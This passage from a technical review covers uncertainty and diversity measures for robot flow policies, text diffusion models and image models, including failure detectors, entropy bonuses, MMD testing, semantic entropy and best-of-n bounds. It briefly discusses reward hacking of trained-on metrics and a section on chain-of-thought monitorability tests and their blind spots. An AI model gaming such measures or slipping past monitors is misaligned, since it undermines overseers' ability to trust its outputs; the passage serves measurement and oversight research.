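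The method needs no training, but its strength, $\sigma$, has to suit the policy. Lee and Har used $\sigma=0.6$ in simulation and 0.1 on the real robot, where 0.3 lowered the AUROC to 0.40. They chose the real robot's setting using 20 successes and 10 failures, so a developer would still need to record some failures.

Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, get a signal from the single denoising path that the policy computes anyway. If only one movement is possible, an ideal flow carries every starting noise to it in a straight line at constant speed. If several are possible, the flow first heads towards their average and then turns towards one of them. For $n$ denoising steps with velocities $v_1,\dots,v_n$, their score is

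$$\text{accel}=\frac{n\sum_{i=2}^{n}\lVert v_i-v_{i-1}\rVert}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert v_i\rVert}.$$

Four steps at a velocity of 1 score 0. Velocities of 1, 1, 2 and 2 score 0.67, so a change of speed raises the score even if the path stays straight.

With thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms, this score caught an average of 69% of failures across nine settings, compared with 64% for the LSTM or feature-based detector from *SAFE*. The lead comes entirely from the one real-robot test, where this score caught 94% of failures and the *SAFE* detector caught 38%, but the *SAFE* detector had been trained on only six attempts. Across the eight simulated settings, the *SAFE* detector caught about one percentage point more failures.

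The score can also show which part of a robot is uncertain. When the researchers covered the left wrist camera of a two-armed robot, the left arm's score rose from 0.057 to 0.095, while the right arm's barely changed. But the score misses confident mistakes. In one simulated kitchen, the policy turned on the wrong burner instead of turning off the correct one, and the score stayed low. Rao and colleagues attribute the error to the vision-language model, which had misinterpreted the instruction. Drawing more movements from the action head would probably not have revealed the error.

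STAC, one of the methods in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), compares successive plans. If a robot plans 50 movements, carries out ten and plans again, the two plans overlap for 40 movements. A large difference between the plans over that overlap suggests that the policy is switching between courses of action. Random noise also makes plans differ, so STAC samples several plans each time and measures a statistical distance between the two sets, such as the maximum mean discrepancy.

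STAC works only if successive plans overlap. OpenVLA plans one movement at a time, so STAC can't be used with it. In a setting where π0.5 carried out each plan in full before making another, STAC caught only 6% of failures. STAC can also miss a failure when a robot sticks to a bad plan, so Agia pairs it with a vision-language model that checks whether the task is progressing.

### Exploration without a known entropy

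Developers also use uncertainty during training, to keep a robot trying movements it doesn't yet favour. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning does this by adding the policy's entropy to the reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k r(s_k,a_k)+\beta\,H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_k))\right].$$

Here $s_k$ is the situation at moment $k$, $a_k$ is the movement the policy $\pi$ chooses, and $\beta$ sets the weight on variety. The best policy gives each movement a density proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$, where $Q$ is the expected total future reward after that movement, including later entropy bonuses. This is the exponential tilt without a reference model. Developers often let the training program adjust $\beta$ to keep the entropy near a target.

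The traditional policy for continuous movements is a bell curve whose centre and width are set by a network, so its entropy has a simple formula. But one bell curve can't represent two separate options. If a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, a curve covering both routes is centred on the obstacle. Flow and diffusion policies can represent both routes, but their entropy has no simple formula.

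With a random sampler, the substitute for action entropy that takes the least compute is the entropy of the whole denoising path. If the noise widths are fixed, this entropy is constant, as in image models, so the entropy bonus has no effect. If the policy learns the widths, it can increase the bonus by adding noise that never affects the movement.

Suppose a movement is a single number and the policy takes two denoising steps. The first step draws an intermediate value from a bell curve of width $w$. The second ignores that value and draws the movement from a bell curve of width 0.1, so $w$ has no effect on the robot's behavior.

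| Width $w$ of the first step | Entropy of the movement | Path entropy | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.88 | −1.77 | −2.69 |
| 1 | −0.88 | 0.54 | −0.88 |
| 10 | −0.88 | 2.84 | −48.08 |

Training on path entropy would keep increasing $w$, because each tenfold increase adds 2.3 nats to the bonus without lowering the reward. If the program adjusts $\beta$ automatically, it will reduce it in response to the high path entropy, and the robot will explore too little. Path entropy is never below the entropy of the output for discrete choices, but it can be for continuous movements, as the first row shows, because the entropy of the path given the movement can be negative.

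The last column uses a lower bound. Let $z$ be the denoising path and $q(z\mid a)$ a fixed process that adds noise to a finished movement. Then

$$H(a)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{(z,a)\sim p}\left[\log q(z\mid a)-\log p(z,a)\right].$$

The gap is the average KL divergence between the policy's paths to a movement and the paths that $q$ would give. In the example, $q$ draws the intermediate value from a bell curve of width 1, so the bound is exact at $w=1$ and falls sharply when $w$ grows to 10. Training can raise this bound only by making the movements more varied or by closing the gap, so a high value guarantees varied movements. When $\beta$ is set automatically, a loose bound underestimates the entropy, so the program raises $\beta$ and the robot explores more than the developer intended. Path entropy has the opposite effect.

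The ordinary ELBO doesn't offer this protection. It is never above the log-likelihood, so its negative gives an upper bound on entropy. A policy rewarded for raising that bound could loosen the ELBO without making its movements more varied.

For a deterministic flow, the entropy follows from the divergence of the velocity field:

$$H(a)=H(\epsilon)-\mathbb{E}\left[\int_0^1\nabla\cdot v(x_t,t)\,dt\right],$$

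where $\epsilon$ is the starting noise. The more the flow squeezes the noise together on its way to a movement, the larger the integral and the lower the entropy. The exact calculation is as slow as that of an exact density, which is why Römer and colleagues avoid it in their failure detector. A random estimate is faster but adds noise to the bonus. Training also has to differentiate the divergence itself, which requires second derivatives of the network.

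The integral also describes an ideal flow with infinitely small steps, whereas robots often use about ten. Suppose a policy has collapsed and sends every starting noise to the same movement $a^*$. Its velocity is $(x-a^*)/t$, so the divergence is $1/t$ for each number in the movement. Over ten equal steps, the integral is $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{10}$, or 2.93. Subtracting this from the starting noise's entropy of 1.42 nats per number gives an estimate of −1.51, the same as for a bell curve of width 0.05. But the robot makes exactly the same movement every time, so its true entropy is minus infinity.

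Total collapse reduces a bonus based on this estimate by only $2.93\beta$ per number, which a modest gain in reward could outweigh. A developer can remove the error by using the determinant of each actual step's derivatives to calculate how much that step shrinks the volume around a point. This requires the full matrix of derivatives at every step, so it is practical for single movements but takes a lot of computation for long plans.

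## Measures that can be applied to any generative model

A developer may want to know whether a text diffusion model lost more variety in training than an autoregressive one, or whether a robot became less predictable when engineers replaced its action tokens with a flow. Token entropy can't answer either question, because it means different things in the two language models and doesn't exist for the robot's flow. A measure that allows such comparisons has to meet four requirements:

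- It uses only what the model produces or does.
- It does not depend on units, or on how the sampler reaches its result. Two samplers that give the same output distribution must get the same score. If a sampler changes the outputs, as it can with refusals, the score should change too.
- It responds when the property of interest changes.
- Its error has a known size, or at least a known direction.

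Policy entropy in an image flow model has an exact formula, so it meets the last requirement, but it fails the other three.

### Comparing sets of samples

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the Fréchet distance and the Vendi score need only finished samples, so they work with any model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) measured how many text samples an MMD test needs to check whether companies that run open language models for customers have altered them. For each of 25 prompts, the test compares about 10 continuations from each model, each up to 50 tokens long. One can check whether chance could explain the distance between the two sets by pooling the samples, shuffling them into two new groups many times, and counting how often these groups are as far apart.

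The test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for changes such as watermarks and reduced numerical precision, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flagged 11 of 31 commercial services as different from the published models, at a cost of less than a dollar per service tested.

The result depends on how the test measures similarity. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two texts have the same token, which needs few samples but ignores how tokens combine. Suppose one model writes "she sells" and "they sell" equally often, while another picks each word independently and so gets the grammar wrong half the time. Each word is as common at its position in one model as in the other, so this MMD is zero and the test cannot detect the difference. Text diffusion models are prone to this error. A similarity function that counts shared phrases would detect it, but the one Gao and colleagues tried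 was slower and needed more samples.

If two models use different tokenizers, the test has to compare characters, which makes small changes harder to detect. It still detected every substitution of one model for another, except between closely related Llama models. An autoregressive model and a diffusion model will almost always differ, so detecting a difference between them is of little use. Measuring how far each has moved from its own reference model is more informative.

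The distance between two robot movements also depends on the units used. Converting an arm's rotations from radians to degrees, while leaving its positions in metres, multiplies the rotation differences by about 57 and so gives them more weight in the Euclidean distance. Developers therefore have to fix the scale of each coordinate before they compare two policies.

### Rare behaviour

Passaro and colleagues used 64 images per prompt, which is enough to show a large loss of variety. If a model does something once in 10,000 samples, however, the chance of seeing it at least once in 64 is

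$$1-(1-0.0001)^{64}\approx 0.0064,$$

or 0.64%. A 95% chance of seeing it takes about 30,000 samples. If the behaviour does not appear in 64 samples, a developer can be 95% confident only that its rate is below 4.6%.

A general distance between sets of samples, such as maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is even less sensitive. If a trained model matches its reference except that it shows a new behaviour with probability $\varepsilon$, its squared MMD from the reference is $\varepsilon^2$ times the squared MMD between the new behaviour and ordinary outputs. When $\varepsilon$ is one in 10,000, $\varepsilon^2$ is one in 100 million, while the random error of the estimate is inversely proportional to the number of samples. The test could therefore need roughly 100 million samples, whereas a classifier that recognises the behaviour needs only enough samples for it to appear.

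An exact KL divergence would hardly help developers detect rare behaviour. If training raises the rate of a behaviour from one in a trillion to one in 10,000, the divergence from the reference model is only 0.0017 nats. Developers have to search for rare behaviour specifically, with prompts likely to provoke it.

### What counts as different

For images, the differences a measure captures depend largely on the feature encoder. Tan and colleagues tracked the variance of images in their model's compressed representation during training. This variance stayed nearly constant, while variety in the reward model's features fell. They suggest that the compressed representation mainly records low-level detail. For example, slightly changing the size of the eyes in a portrait shifts the representation, although the picture still shows the same thing.

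Switching between two good encoders can change which model scores as more varied. When Tan and colleagues added a policy entropy bonus to Flow-GRPO, the Vendi score fell slightly with DINO but rose slightly with CLIP. A developer who reported the score from only one encoder could describe the same change as either a loss or a gain in diversity.

The compressed representation can still be useful. Passaro and colleagues computed their MMD in it, and on every measure of drift this did about as well as their version based on the Fréchet distance, which needed three encoders. MMD compares whole distributions, while variance measures only the overall spread of the images. Before relying on an encoder, a developer can test it on image sets with known variety, such as portraits of one person and portraits of twenty people.

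A measure becomes less trustworthy once training rewards it, because it is then open to reward hacking. Passaro and colleagues therefore did not count a score as evidence for a method trained on the same encoder or a closely related one. Their text-rendering results show why one measure is not enough. Rewarding DreamSim diversity raised the diversity score by 17% over the best run that used only a velocity penalty, but left drift almost unchanged, unlike rewards based on MMD and the Fréchet distance.

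Keeping one encoder out of training helps, but choosing the run that scores best on that encoder introduces a bias. If 16 runs are equally good and their scores have normally distributed random error, the best-scoring run will on average appear 1.77 standard deviations better than it is. Scoring a fresh set of samples from the chosen run removes this bias.

### Semantic entropy

For text, a measure of variety should ignore differences in wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers to a question and group those that imply each other. If $n_k$ of the $n$ answers fall into group $k$, the semantic entropy is

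$$H_{\text{sem}}=-\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}\log\frac{n_k}{n}.$$

Suppose seven answers name Paris and three name Lyon, all in different words. The semantic entropy is 0.61 nats, whereas counting every wording as a separate answer would give 2.30.

Farquhar and colleagues used semantic entropy to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, it predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for the entropy of the token sequences. These figures come from a version that weights each group by the model's own probabilities, which the benchmark *OpenHalDet* (2026) also requires. The version described above only counts answers and did about as well. It is better suited to use across architectures because a diffusion model can usually only estimate those probabilities.

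The counting version tends to be too low. Ten answers can show at most ten meanings, so the estimate can't exceed 2.30 nats, even for a model with a hundred equally likely meanings and a true entropy of 4.61. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, adapt a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed. If $k$ meanings appear in $n$ answers and $f_1$ of them appear only once, a simple estimate of the total is

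$$\frac{kn}{n-f_1}.$$

If ten answers contain five meanings, three of which appear only once, the estimated total is about seven meanings. A refined version of this correction for unseen meanings reduced the mean squared error on biomedical questions from 1.64–2.04 to 0.69–0.83 across five models. But McCabe and colleagues calculated their "true" values from 100 answers weighted by exact probabilities, so the size of the error is known only for autoregressive models.

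A model that makes the same mistake every time has a semantic entropy of zero. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) still describes such consistent errors as difficult to identify. Grouping can also go wrong, as when Farquhar and colleagues got a high entropy because some answers gave a full date and others only the year. The method is also less effective on longer answers, according to *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025). In long texts, one false claim often leads to another. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that these follow-on claims were nearly four times as common as first false claims but had 28–34% lower semantic entropy.

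On text diffusion models, semantic entropy has predicted errors poorly. Weng, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, report average AUROCs of 0.559 for LLaDA-8B and 0.628 for Dream-7B over three sets of questions. On common-sense questions, LLaDA's score was about 0.44, worse than chance. Their own measure uses the denoising path:

$$\text{TRE}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{t}{T}\sum_{i\in G_t}H_t(i),$$

where $T$ is the number of steps, $G_t$ is the set of positions the sampler fills at step $t$, and $H_t(i)$ is the network's entropy at position $i$. TRE gives more weight to later steps, where the model tends to settle names and other specific facts. It needs only one answer and averaged 0.827 for LLaDA and 0.811 for Dream. Because it adds up entropies instead of averaging them, some of its advantage may come from the length of the answers.

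Semantic entropy may still correctly measure how much a diffusion model's answers vary, despite these results. If LLaDA often repeats the same wrong answer, a low value is correct, but it gives no warning of the error. Sampling temperature also complicates comparisons between models, because it affects how much the answers vary and may not have the same effect in both designs.

### Best-of-n selection

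One way of improving a model's outputs has a known limit on KL divergence, even when nobody can compute the model's likelihoods. In best-of-n selection, the model generates $n$ samples and a reward picks the highest-scoring one. The KL divergence between the selected outputs and the model's ordinary outputs satisfies

$$D_{\text{KL}}\le\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For $n=16$, the limit is $2.773-0.938$, or about 1.84 nats. Many papers treated this formula as the exact divergence until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their proof covers models with finitely many possible outputs. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, extended the bound to continuous outputs and gave conditions under which it is exact, including that rewards never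 tie.

Suppose we draw $n$ samples and select the one with the highest score. Let $u$ be the share of the model's ordinary outputs that score below a given output. If that output is one of the samples, it is selected when the other $n-1$ all score lower, which has probability $u^{n-1}$. It could be any of the $n$ samples, so selection multiplies its probability or density by $nu^{n-1}$. The model's unknown probabilities cancel in this ratio. Without ties, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1 for ordinary outputs. For selected outputs, the average of $\log u$ is $-1/n$, so the average log-ratio is $\log n-(n-1)/n$.

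Ties make the true divergence smaller. In an example from Beirami and colleagues, a model has two equally likely outputs, and one earns a higher reward. The divergence can't exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, for any $n$, but the formula's value keeps growing as $n$ increases. For long texts the formula is usually close, because the model rarely writes the same text twice. If no text has a probability above one in a million, the formula for $n=16$ is too high by at most 0.0005 nats.

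Selection also limits rare behaviour much more tightly than a bound based only on its KL divergence would. The multiplier $nu^{n-1}$ is never above $n$, so a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 ordinary samples can occur at most 16 times in 10,000 after best-of-16 selection. A trained model with the same KL divergence of 1.84 nats could show the behaviour in 26% of its samples.

The bound does not prevent a loss of variety, though. If half of a model's images are of one kind and score slightly higher than the rest, best-of-16 selection picks that kind more than 99.99% of the time. Selection also requires generating 16 samples for each one used. To avoid this, developers sometimes train a model to imitate the selected samples, as the developers of Llama 2 did. The bound does not apply to the new model.

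Best-of-n can also help to interpret other measures of drift, such as MMD. A developer could measure the MMD between a model's ordinary outputs and its best-of-4, best-of-16 and best-of-64 selections, then see where a fine-tuned model's MMD falls on that scale. This would not give the fine-tuned model's KL divergence, because two models can have the same MMD but different KL divergences.

### Changing the input and checking an observer

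Engels and colleagues used monitorability tests on DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 to measure whether an observer can tell why a model behaves as it does, which samples alone do not show. They changed the input and asked an observer to infer the effect of the change. The method does not depend on how either model generates text.

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) sets out the scoring in detail. Let $a_1$ and $a_0$ be the rates at which the model gives a certain answer with and without a hint towards it. At least a share $(a_1-a_0)/a_1$ of those answers must be due to the hint. If the observer attributes a share $f$ of them to the hint, its sensitivity is

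$$S=\min\left(1,\;\frac{f\,a_1}{a_1-a_0}\right).$$

The full score multiplies $S$ by $\sqrt{c_0c_1}$, where $c_0$ is the share of responses without the hint that the observer correctly clears, and $c_1$ is the share it clears among responses that had the hint but gave a different answer. If the hint raises the rate of the hinted answer from 20% to 50%, at least 60% of the hinted answers are due to it. An observer that flags 45% of the hinted answers and clears 90% of each of the other two groups scores $0.75\times0.9$, or about 0.68.

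Testers have to discard questions on which the hint has no effect, and this can bias the score. Suppose a hint does nothing, and the model gives the answer half the time with or without it. With ten samples for each condition, 41% of such questions will still appear to show a positive effect by chance, averaging 21 percentage points. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) therefore uses separate samples for choosing questions and for scoring.

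The score also depends on the observer, although in a check on one logic task, Wang and colleagues found that three different judge models agreed unanimously more than 90% of the time. The method covers only changes in the outcome, so, as *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out, it misses cases where the input alters the model's reasoning but not its answer.

A robot policy or image model may not produce written reasoning, but the same test could still work if the observer could see the movements, the intermediate states or the output of a probe. The result would then depend on the observer's tools as well as the model, so comparisons would need to specify both.

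### Why developers should keep the specific measures

Measures that work on any model usually need many samples. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) compared the test by Gao and colleagues with their own method, which works only on autoregressive models. Their method sends the single letter "x" and compares the log-probabilities of the first token of the reply, averaged over ten requests. They tested both methods, and a simple check of accuracy on 100 algebra questions, on 290 altered versions of five language models.

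| Method | Average AUROC | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing sampled texts | 0.670 | $146 |
| Accuracy on algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The log-probabilities could reveal a single step of fine-tuning, but only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach provided them. The method also can't tell a harmless software update from a change to the model. The algebra check needs only outputs too, and it did much better than the general comparison of texts.

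Diffusion and flow models allow similar shortcuts. A developer with access to both versions of a model could give them the same half-masked text and compare their token probabilities, or give them the same noisy image and compare their velocities. Either test would detect a change in the model's predictions with little compute, but it wouldn't show whether the finished outputs had changed.

Two models can be compared even when only one of them provides probabilities. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test that takes one text from the unknown model and about 100 from a reference model, then ranks them by the reference model's probabilities. If the two models match, the unknown model's text should be equally likely to have any rank. The unknown model can be of any design, because the test uses only its text.

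Model-specific measures can also be used while a model is still training or producing an answer. Token entropy is available at every training step of a language model, and a stream monitor can stop an answer before the user sees it. A comparison of finished samples cannot provide either of these checks. Developers can even calculate opaque serial depth before training starts, when there are no outputs to test.

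Exact probabilities are especially useful for rare behaviour. An autoregressive model can compute the exact probability of a given harmful answer in one pass, even if it would write that answer only once in a trillion attempts. Exact replay can do the same, more slowly, for the masked diffusion models it covers. Each probability is for one exact wording, so the total probability of the behaviour could be much higher.

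Developers can use the two kinds of measure together by tracking a specific, low-compute measure throughout training and comparing it with samples at a few checkpoints. For an image model, they could record the velocity penalty at every step and generate 64 images per prompt at each checkpoint. If the images become alike while the penalty stays steady, developers can stop relying on the penalty as a sign of variety. A new reward, sampler or noise schedule can change how the measure relates to the samples, so developers have to repeat the comparison after each change.
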